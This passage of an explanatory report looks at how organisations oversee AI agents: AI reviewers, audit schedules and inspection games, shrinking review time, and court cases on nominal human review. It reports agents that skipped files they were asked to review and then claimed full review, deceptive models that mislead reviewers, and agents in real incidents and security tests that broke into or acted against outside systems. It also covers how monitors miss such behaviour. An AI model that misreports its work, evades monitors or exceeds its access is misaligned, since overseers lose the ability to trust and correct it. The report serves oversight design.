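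Data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and users may choose different modes for different kinds of work. Still, for many users the alternative to an AI reviewer is no reviewer, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

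One argument against relying on AI reviewers is that they often judge an action by its text, although its effects depend on the files it uses. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system first runs each command in a sandbox, shows an AI reviewer what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer objects. With this system, 6.7% of test tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems, including auto mode with a different company's model as its classifier. The method would be harder to use for the shop's deployment, because the sandbox has no network access and so could not reach the live database, and nobody can undo changes made outside the sandbox.

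AI reviewers can also review badly without anyone noticing. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In most of those runs, the agents claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the skipped files. Wang, Wen and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs, using an AI model to annotate them. They found that 72% of the logs contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. An AI reviewer's report that it checked every file is therefore no better evidence of scrutiny than a person's click on "approve".

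A deliberately deceptive agent is a harder problem. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which their AI reviewer could be misled, and they warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a dangerous request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The swap can make agents safer, but an organisation should not count it as human review. In OpenAI's illustrative breakdown, the AI reviewer checked 7.2% of actions and people decided on 0.03%. Reporting 7.2% as coverage would hide how few actions people saw. Reporting the two percentages separately is clearer, along with the AI reviewer's precision and recall and the number of unflagged actions that people read to estimate them.

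People can still oversee a system in which AI makes most decisions if they check samples of what it blocks and allows, and have the authority to change its rules or turn it off. They should also keep some decisions for themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, so the shop's deployment command should go to a developer whether or not the filter flags it.

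## How often to audit

An organisation that checks samples of its agents' actions must also decide how often to check. The audit interval, which is the time or number of actions between one retrospective check and the next, affects how long a recurring fault goes unnoticed. If a change to an agent's instructions makes the agent pay some refunds twice, it will keep doing so until someone finds out. The time from the first double refund to the discovery of the fault is the detection delay.

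### From interval to delay

Suppose an organisation audits at a fixed interval I, and each audit has a probability q of finding the fault. The fault can begin at any point between two audits, so the next audit comes I/2 later on average. If that audit misses the fault, the organisation has to wait a full interval for another chance. Finding the fault takes an average of 1/q audits, so the expected delay is

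I/2 + I × (1/q − 1) = I × (1/q − 1/2)

Suppose the online shop's agents now take 5,000 actions a day and 1% of these have the fault. Once a week, a colleague audits 100 actions and detects 70% of the faulty ones she sees. The sampling formula used for financial audits gives q = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.7)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.50. The expected delay is 10.4 days. In that time the agents take about 52,000 actions, of which about 520 are faulty.

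| Schedule | Chance that one audit finds the fault | Average delay | Faulty actions before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reviews once a week | 50% | 10.4 days | 520 |
| The same 100 spread over seven days | 10% | 10.0 days | 500 |
| 100 reviews every day | 50% | 1.5 days | 74 |

Spreading the same reviews over the week gains almost nothing, because each daily audit is so small that it usually misses the fault. The colleague reviews one action in 350 and detects 70% of the faulty ones she reviews, so about 500 faulty actions occur before her first catch, whether she audits weekly or daily. A fault in only 0.1% of actions would last about 100 days and still produce about 500 faulty actions. To catch a fault after about 100 faulty actions, the shop would have to review about 71 actions a day, which takes nearly two and a half hours at two minutes each.

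These figures assume that each audit samples only recent actions, all taken after the fault began. If the colleague samples the whole week, as she should to estimate the week's error rate, the first audit after the fault begins will include many actions from before the fault. The average delay then rises to about 13.5 days for weekly audits but only 10.5 for daily ones, so spreading out the reviews shortens it by about three days.

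Shorter intervals help much more when any single audit would reveal the fault. If an agent has stopped logging refunds, anyone who compares the log with the payment provider's records will notice. In that case q is 1 and the average delay is half the interval, so switching from weekly to daily audits reduces it from 3.5 days to half a day.

Some faults also last much longer than average. When q is about 0.50, 6% of faults survive four weekly audits and so last more than three weeks. The formula assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching the fault. If the reviewer cannot recognise the fault at all, q is zero and they will miss it however often they audit.

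### Days or actions

If the shop's agents take ten times as many actions, the weekly audit of 100 still finds the fault after an average of 10.4 days. By then, however, the agents have taken 520,000 actions, and 5,200 of those are faulty, ten times as many as before.

Stating the interval in actions prevents this. At the old volume, a week's work was 35,000 actions. If the shop reviews 100 actions out of every 35,000, the audits now come about every 17 hours and the expected number of faulty actions stays at 520. The shop has to pay for ten times as many reviews, but the rule makes that cost visible. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) gives a similar example from aviation, where US regulations require aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

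Agents can also work in bursts. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions in four and a half days, most of them in a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). A daily audit could therefore have come after thousands of actions, whereas auditing every 1,000 actions would have required 17 audits. OpenAI did not notice for a week, according to unnamed sources cited in iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026).

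A limit based only on the number of actions fails for agents that act rarely. An agent that takes 100 actions a week would need almost seven years to reach a limit of 35,000. It is safer to set a time limit as well and audit when the agent reaches either one.

### Annual, interim and continuous auditing

Financial auditors traditionally examine a company's accounts once a year. If a control fails at a random time and the annual audit is certain to find the failure, the failure still goes unnoticed for six months on average. Many auditors therefore do some of their testing during the year, which is called interim testing. In continuous auditing, software tests transactions as the company records them and passes the exceptions to a person.

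A typical fraud went undetected for 12 months, long enough to span a whole annual cycle, according to the 2026 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), as reported by Professional Security (2026). In the survey's 2018 edition, the *Report to the Nations*, organisations that monitored their data had 52% lower fraud losses and detected fraud 58% faster than those that did not. For surprise audits, the figures were 51% and 54%. In the 2026 edition, median losses were 53% lower with data monitoring and 50% lower with surprise audits, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* (2026).

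These correlations probably overstate what either method does on its own. All 18 controls in the 2018 edition were associated with lower losses and faster detection, which suggests that well-run organisations tend to have many controls at once. The ACFE also studied only frauds that happened, so its data cannot show how many frauds the prospect of an audit prevented.

An automated monitor that reads an agent's log audits it continuously. This reduces the interval almost to zero, but only for faults the monitor can detect. The delay also depends on when a person acts on the alert. If the monitor flags a double refund on Monday and nobody reads the alerts until Friday, the agent keeps paying double until then.

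### Unannounced audits

The formula for delay assumes that faults occur independently of the audit schedule, but people who know the schedule may change their behaviour to suit it. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors measured air pollution only once every six days, on dates known in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data and found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to time reductions in pollution to the monitoring schedule.

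Economists and mathematicians study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector decides when to check and an inspectee decides when to break a rule. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), such a game typically has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with particular probabilities.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a game by the mathematician Melvin Dresher. In a simple case of Dresher's game, the inspector has one inspection to use in two periods. The inspectee can break the rule once and can see whether the inspection has already taken place. He gains 1 if he gets away with it and loses 1 if the inspector catches him.

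If the inspector always comes in the first period, the inspectee waits for the second and gains 1. If she always comes in the second, he breaks the rule in the first and again gains 1. Suppose instead that she inspects the first period with probability p. Breaking the rule in the first period then gives him an average of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. If he waits, he gains 1 when she has already used her inspection. Otherwise he knows that she is coming, obeys the rule and gains nothing, so waiting is worth p on average. She does best to make the two options equal:

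1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3

His expected gain falls from 1 to 1/3, although she does the same number of inspections. If he would lose eight times as much by getting caught as he would gain by succeeding, the same reasoning gives p = 1/10 and an expected gain of 1/10.

Von Stengel also shows that if the inspector can commit to her random schedule in advance, the inspectee obeys the rule for as long as the inspector has inspections left. An organisation with a fixed number of audits should therefore hide the fact that it has used the last one. One way is to audit with a probability of one in seven at the end of every day. The shop still averages one audit a week, and an audit on Monday doesn't make one on Tuesday any less likely.

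However, random timing makes accidental faults last longer, because some gaps between audits are long. With the daily lottery, a fault that any audit would reveal lasts an average of 6.5 days, compared with 3.5 under a fixed weekly schedule. In a model of a regulator that inspects a firm, Varas and colleagues similarly find that fixed dates work best when the regulator mainly wants information, and random dates when it mainly wants to keep the firm from slacking or from making an effort only just before an inspection. If both matter, the best policy in the model is to leave the firm alone for a set time after each inspection and then inspect at random times.

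The shop could do this by skipping three days after each audit, then auditing each day with a probability of one in four. That still averages one audit a week and cuts the average delay to 4.4 days. The drawback is that everyone knows there will be no audit for three days after the last one.

Surprise audits matter less for agents than for polluters if the log is complete and nobody can alter it. An air monitor records only the air that passes it that day, and Dresher's inspector can catch only a violation that happens while she is there. An audit of an agent's log can cover every action since the last audit, so it can still find faults that happened when nobody was watching. The reviewer's choice of actions still has to be unpredictable. Surprise audits are more useful for checking the people who approve actions, who may read more carefully in a week when they expect an audit. Seeded errors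 already check these people without warning during ordinary work.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Auditing more often cannot undo permanent damage. If the shop's deployment erases the refund records at 10:00 and there is no backup, an audit at 10:05 helps the affected customers no more than an audit on Friday.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident in which a model's actions affected 15 outside systems within about an hour. Even if Anthropic had audited every hour and missed nothing, it would have noticed after half an hour on average. Only a control applied before the model acted, such as an approval request, an automatic block or a closed network, could have protected all 15 systems.

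At the 0.8% share that Anthropic estimated, 40 of the shop's 5,000 daily actions would be irreversible. Reviewing all 40 in advance, at two minutes each, would take 80 minutes a day.

Many other actions can be undone only for a while. If the shop keeps backups for 14 days, it has that long to find a fault that corrupts customer records. Two weekly audits will take place in that time. If each has a 50% chance of finding the fault, there is a 25% chance that both will miss it and the shop will lose the last good copy. The shop could audit more thoroughly or keep its backups longer, and longer storage may well be cheaper.

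### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found in July 2026 that agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

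The conduct took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system. The staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Nearly all of the delay, about three days, therefore came before anyone knew there was a problem.

The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and acknowledges that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The alert led staff to only one run at first. They found all ten by searching the full set of 122 runs with software and expert reading.

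Periodic audits might easily have done worse. A weekly audit would have fallen within those three days less than half the time. Someone reading ten of the 122 runs at random would have had a 59% chance of seeing at least one of the ten problem runs, but only an 8% chance of seeing any particular one. The most serious attempt failed because it needed approval from a maintainer of a public software project outside AISI, who refused it. That review happened before the action took effect, and AISI had not arranged it.

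AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests and began auditing past ones for similar behaviour. By 1 October it had added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access and was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic took much longer to discover its own incidents. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either. The search took about a day, so the three-month delay came mainly from not searching earlier. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

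That search also missed a fourth incident, from January, because it wrongly left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic (2026) found the incident in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering records for an outside investigator. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as the four.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had found first. Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that affected the 15 systems, because that reasoning led them to classify the model's surroundings as simulated. For a fault like this, q may be close to zero, and running the same monitor every hour instead of every week would barely shorten the delay.

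## What happens to review time when output grows

The online shop can start more agents in minutes, but hiring and training another reviewer takes weeks. If its reviewers' total hours grow by 20% a year while its agents' actions double every six months, review time per action falls to 30% of its starting level within a year.

### The arithmetic of growth

Actions that double every six months quadruple in a year, so attention per action after one year is 1.2 / 4, or 0.30, of what it was. After y years it is

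A(y) = A(0) × [(1 + g) / 2^(12/m)]^y

where g is the yearly growth in reviewer hours and m is the number of months in which actions double.

Suppose the shop starts with 180 actions a day and six hours of review, enough for two minutes per action.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time per day | 6 hours | 7.2 hours | 8.6 hours |
| Actions per day | 180 | 720 | 2,880 |
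| Attention per action | 120 s | 36 s | 11 s |
| Review time needed for two minutes each | 6 hours | 24 hours | 96 hours |

Faster hiring makes little difference. If reviewer hours grew by 40% a year instead of 20%, review time per action after one year would be 35% of its starting level instead of 30%. If reviewer hours still grew by 20% but actions doubled once a year instead of twice, it would be 60%.

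Better agents offset only part of the decline. Suppose 5% of the shop's actions are faulty at the start, and reviewers who spend two minutes on an action detect 80% of the faulty ones. They catch 7.2 faulty actions a day and miss 1.8. A year later the agents are four times as reliable, so nine of their 720 daily actions are faulty, the same number as before. The reviewers have time to spend two minutes on only 216 of these actions. If they choose them at random, they catch 2.2 faulty ones and miss 6.8, almost four times as many as they missed at the start.

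### Ways to respond

The next table applies five responses to the shop's situation after one year, with 720 actions and 7.2 hours of review a day and an error rate that is still 5%. Reviewers detect 80% of faulty actions when they spend two minutes on each action and 20% when they spend 36 seconds. The filter picks 216 actions a day, which include 80% of the faulty ones.

| Response | Actions | Coverage | Time per item reviewed | Attention per action | Faulty caught | Faulty missed |
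|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 180 | 100% | 120 s | 120 s | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Review a random share | 720 | 30% | 120 s | 36 s | 8.6 | 27.4 |
| Review everything faster | 720 | 100% | 36 s | 36 s | 7.2 | 28.8 |
| Review what a filter picks | 720 | 30% | 120 s | 36 s | 23.0 | 13.0 |
| Review actions in groups of four | 720 | 100% | 144 s | 36 s | 7.2 | 28.8 |
| Slow the agents down | 216 | 100% | 120 s | 120 s | 8.6 | 2.2 |

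Grouping actions makes the reported numbers look best. Coverage is complete and the time per item rises from 120 seconds to 144, but each action gets less than a third of the review time it did before. Some of the benefit may be real, because a reviewer who reads four related actions together has to learn their history only once. The table does not include the time saved this way.

The filter catches far more faulty actions than a random selection does, yet the two have the same coverage, depth and attention per action. Telling them apart requires measuring how many faulty actions the filter misses. Slowing the agents is the only response that keeps attention per action at two minutes, and it reduces the shop's output by 504 actions a day. Slowing only the agents that can do serious damage would reduce output less.

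In every row, reviewers catch at least as many faulty actions as they did at the start, so the number of catches again gives no warning.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

The most detailed figures on how far agents' output can outgrow people's attention come from Anthropic, a company that makes agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which draws on company records and interviews with 17 employees, reports that by August the interactive agents that employees direct were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) puts the ratio in the company's research organisations at 19 to one.

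Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the researchers added up the time of all subagents, so ten subagents that each run for six minutes count as one hour. They left out waits longer than 30 minutes and assumed that every employee works 40 hours a week. Employees who did nothing except supervise would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work at a ratio of six to one, and about three minutes at 19 to one.

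Dominguez reports that commits (saved sets of changes to the code) per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. If engineers spent the same total time on review as before, each commit would get about a fifth as much time. Hiring does not solve this, because new engineers also direct agents. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that the company tripled in size in a year, and Anthropic reports elsewhere that its merges per day grew more than tenfold.

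Commits are an imprecise measure of work because an agent can split one change into several. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, and found that output rose after adoption. They caution that adoption was not random and that "more code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact".

In interactive sessions, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. This waiting limits output, but it does not measure review time, because the person may be doing something else. If people answered instantly or let the agents continue without them, the same sessions could do up to five times as much work, and human attention per action could fall to a fifth of its current level.

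The researchers also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They assumed 0.75 words per token (the unit in which a model produces text) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the hours for four groups. The word counts below are calculated from those hours and the assumed reading speed.

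| Group | Hours to read one week's output | Words | Share readable in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 100% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 100% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million | 9% |

An engineer who read for five hours a week would get through about 1% of the output. Even that assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which suits ordinary prose. If a line of code contains ten words, that speed is 1,500 lines an hour, more than seven times the 200 lines an hour at which programmers in older studies found about half of the defects.

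However, nobody needs to read all the output. Agents write drafts that they later replace, and much of the agent-written code in the SWE-chat logs never reached a commit. The figures are also averages, which a few people with many agents could raise a great deal. The 424 hours therefore show that people can't read everything, but not how much review the work needs.

Ordinary users of Claude Code probably have much less to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, one prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which takes nearly ten minutes to read at the same speed. At that rate, an engineer would need about 2,650 prompts a week to produce 6.4 million words, so Anthropic's engineers presumably get far more output from each prompt.

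The number of actions per prompt also depends on how much the user delegates. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when users made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when the agent made most of the decisions about what to do. A user who spends one minute checking the result of each prompt would average about 7.5 seconds per action in the first case and less than four in the second.

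Anthropic's employees have responded by using more of their sessions to manage agents. The study calls this "meta-work" and includes in it writing reusable instructions, planning work for several agents, having one agent review another and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and Hochstein reports that the share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. An automated classifier produced these figures from one-line summaries of 2,000 sessions. The figures measure shares of sessions, not working hours, and much of the meta-work is planning rather than oversight.

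Meta-work can improve oversight even while review time per action falls. An engineer who spends a day building a monitor reviews no actions that day, but may find more faults afterwards because the monitor shows her where to look. Agents currently give her little help with this. One engineer said that agents, like children, ask for help as urgently with a minor problem, such as opening a juice box, as with a serious one, such as a cut finger.

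Meetings are also taking up more of people's time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and that the increase is 16% for technical staff who do not manage anyone. An organisation that forecasts its review capacity from headcount alone would miss this increase.

### Code review at other companies

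Anthropic is an unusual company, and it sells the agents it studied. The best independent evidence comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

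*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. After ten months, pull requests per engineer had nearly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The pull requests had also become larger, so engineers did not reach the target merely by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

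Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. If reviewers' total time stayed the same, they spent about half as long on each pull request, and less than half as long on each line of code because the pull requests were also larger. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comments. A reviewer can read carefully and still leave no comment, but the increase in such approvals at twice the workload is a reason to test what reviewers notice.

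He and colleagues consider the company a favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limits, so output may grow more slowly elsewhere. Developers also chose when to start using AI, which makes the exact effect on output uncertain. The rise in reviewers' workload was counted directly and does not depend on the estimate of that effect.

Vendors' figures show larger changes but are harder to interpret. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites the analytics firm Faros AI, which compared periods of low and high AI use at its customers. Median time in review rose by 441.5%, and pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Time in review includes waiting, so it could have risen because queues grew longer, even if the reviews themselves got shorter. The second figure may be a count rather than a share. If so, and if total merges grew by more than 31.3%,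 the share of pull requests merged without review fell.

Review time for agents' work has fallen in public projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that, early in the period studied, over half of agents' pull requests on GitHub were merged without review.

By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the 14% for pull requests that people wrote. This is good evidence that people don't simply stop looking as volume grows. However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) measures visible traces of review, such as comments, so it can show that coverage rose but not how long anyone looked.

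Reviewers report more pressure. Most respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said that the number of pull requests had increased. In the same survey, 25.9% called low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers a major problem, and 34.8% called them a minor issue.

### How organisations are adapting

Coding agents opened more than 17 million pull requests on GitHub in June 2026, according to Treude and Baltes. Reviewing each one for five minutes, the minimum SmartBear recommends, would occupy about 9,000 people full time.

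Treude and Baltes examined 50 documents in which companies, maintainers and developers discuss what to do about this. Projects most often reported that they had restricted who may submit changes. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for. The web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers. GitHub now lets projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, or turn off pull requests altogether.

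These rules slow incoming work to a rate reviewers can handle, as in the last row of the shop's table. They restore a limit that used to come from the effort of writing code. The drawback is that newcomers have fewer ways to show what they can do, and a project that turns them away may have fewer experienced reviewers later. A company can do the same with its own agents by limiting how many changes each team may have awaiting review.

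Fourteen of the documents propose ranking changes by risk. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) presents a related method, which uses simple features, such as a change's size and the types of file it touches, to predict which pull requests will take the most work to review. Among 33,707 pull requests by agents, the top 20% of its ranking contained 69% of the high-effort ones. This can help a team plan its time, but a change that takes little effort to review, such as the shop's one-line deployment command, may still be dangerous.

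Many teams also use AI to review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* tested whether developers who did so had less trouble keeping up.

The 2026 survey found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty. Its interviews suggest that developers turn to AI review because they are already overloaded, which is one reason a simple comparison could mislead.

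Some proposals move review out of pull requests. Zed, which makes a code editor, built a tool called Delta in which developers review and merge changes inside their conversations with agents. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had used it to make 570 changes to Delta's own code without any pull requests. An organisation that calculates coverage from pull requests would count none of that review. Treude and Baltes warn that Faros AI's figure for unreviewed merges, which also comes from pull-request records, could rise further as review moves out of them, even if someone reviewed every change.

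Four documents suggest reviewing the instructions given to an agent instead of the code it writes. This would save a lot of time, but it would not have helped the online shop, because the instruction to repair the discount codes was reasonable. Treude and Baltes found no measurements in the 50 documents of whether any proposed method improves review.

A company can also give people different jobs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. If agents take over some of an engineer's writing, part of the time saved could go to review. Reviewer hours could then grow much faster than headcount for a while, until no writing time is left to convert.

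### Whether the code got worse

Code has not become visibly worse at either company, even though each change gets less attention. At Anthropic, the researchers compared agent-written and hand-written code that the same person had committed in the same month and directory. Park lists the signs of poor quality they looked for, including code that engineers deleted within 90 days or removed to fix a bug, changes they undid, notes marking unfinished work, and unreliable tests. Dominguez reports that engineers removed or undid both kinds of code at the same rate. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, more cautiously reports no statistically significant difference.

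This comparison holds the programmer and the part of the code constant, which makes it fairer than comparing different teams, but programmers may still keep the hardest changes for themselves. More importantly, it measures the effect of who wrote the code rather than how much attention reviewers gave it. Overloaded reviewers may read hand-written code just as quickly as agents' code. If both got worse together, the comparison would show no difference.

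He and colleagues followed one company over time, so their evidence bears more directly on attention. The rates of reverts and of fixes after merging stayed flat while each reviewer's load doubled. Perhaps automated reviewers caught what people no longer did, the AI models made fewer mistakes, or the earlier, slower reviews had not been catching many serious defects.

If the failure rate stays flat while output grows, the number of failures still rises, and customers suffer from those failures even if the company reports only the percentage.

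Reverts and fixes also depend on someone noticing a fault. If reviewers and engineers pay less attention, they may find fewer defects, which would keep the revert rate low. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants left most silent defects unfixed, and such defects could easily stay in the code for more than 90 days. A security flaw may cause no harm for a year, until an attacker finds it.

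Rare disasters hardly affect these rates. If one pull request in 100,000 exposed customers' data, the company that He and colleagues studied would expect about two such leaks among its 196,212 pull requests, and two more reverts would not visibly change the average.

Code history also leaves out most of what agents do outside the code. The shop's agent repaired the discount codes correctly, so nobody would have reason to delete or revert its edits. The task counts as a success by this measure, even though the deployment erased the refund records.

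The shop could test the effect of attention by randomly assigning changes to a two-minute or a 36-second review. Someone who does not know which review each change received would then thoroughly examine the approved changes. If the shop's detection rates are right, about 1% of the changes approved after two minutes would be faulty, compared with about 4% of those approved after 36 seconds. With 500 approved changes in each group, the shop would usually detect that difference. It should run the test on changes that it can hold back until the second examination, so that faults missed in the shorter reviews do not reach customers.

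## Review time as evidence to courts, regulators and the public

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients who sued the company used the figure as evidence that nobody had reviewed their claims. Ten days after the report, a court in Amsterdam found that Uber's human reviews were little more than symbolic, but it did not rely on review times.

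### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

According to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's software checked each claim against a list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When a claim did not match the list, a company doctor rejected it without opening the patient's file. Doctors signed these rejections in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds "to do 50 at a time", or a fifth of a second per claim.

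One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, each claim would have received less than ten seconds on average. The conclusion that nobody read the files therefore doesn't depend on how Cigna timed its doctors. Anyone who knows the number of decisions and the reviewers' working hours can calculate this upper limit on average review time, and it applies however active time is defined.

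Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and a spokesperson told Becker's for *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* that the company "categorically" disagreed with it. Cigna said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. Alan Muney, a former executive who helped design the system, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If he is right, the medical judgement was made when the list was drawn up, and reading each file would mostly add cost.

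The 1.2 seconds therefore cannot show how many rejections were wrong. In one wrong rejection described by ProPublica, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an independent reviewer later overturned it. Appeals also cannot show how common such mistakes are, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

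The patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) cites ProPublica for the 1.2-second figure. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed, but ruled that none of the plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits. He gave them leave to amend that claim. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that the system had denied their treatment. An average over 300,000 claims cannot show how a company handled any one of them, so a plaintiff needs the record of her own claim.

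In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they state that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. When they filed this proposal, it was still undecided whether 1.2 seconds can count as a review. They proposed that the plaintiffs apply for class-action status by 29 October, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A second class action over the same system is under way in Connecticut.

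### The Uber and Ola rulings

The Amsterdam cases depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Uber closed four drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud, but said that people had made the final decisions. WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary of the original case describes a rule that two members of Uber's risk team had to agree. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's analysis of the appeal, says that Uber's protocols also required them to look at facts beyond the software's output.

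The lower court accepted that people had been involved, but on 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal disagreed. According to Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers where one member advised the drivers' lawyer, the appeal court found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

According to BDK Advokati, Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions on three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's April 2023 summary adds that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent. The fourth driver had been interviewed before Uber closed the account, and the court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

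A log showing that each review took twenty minutes might have helped Uber, but it would not have shown whether the reviewers could change the result, which was the court's main question. Records of how often they rejected the software's recommendations, and why, would have been better evidence.

The court also ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of that ruling, human oversight must be meaningful rather than "just a token act". The court ordered Ola to give its drivers enough information about its automated decisions to understand the reasons for them.

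These rulings may also encourage companies to add nominal reviewers. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, points out that the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, though Austria's regulator had interpreted the right more broadly. If a company can persuade a court that a person was meaningfully involved, it does not have to explain the algorithm under this rule, even if the algorithm largely determined the result.

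Uber's later fine did not depend on review time either. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts and not telling drivers enough about the deactivations. The French regulator CNIL reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The company has appealed, and no court had made a final decision by 8 October, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

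### What the law requires

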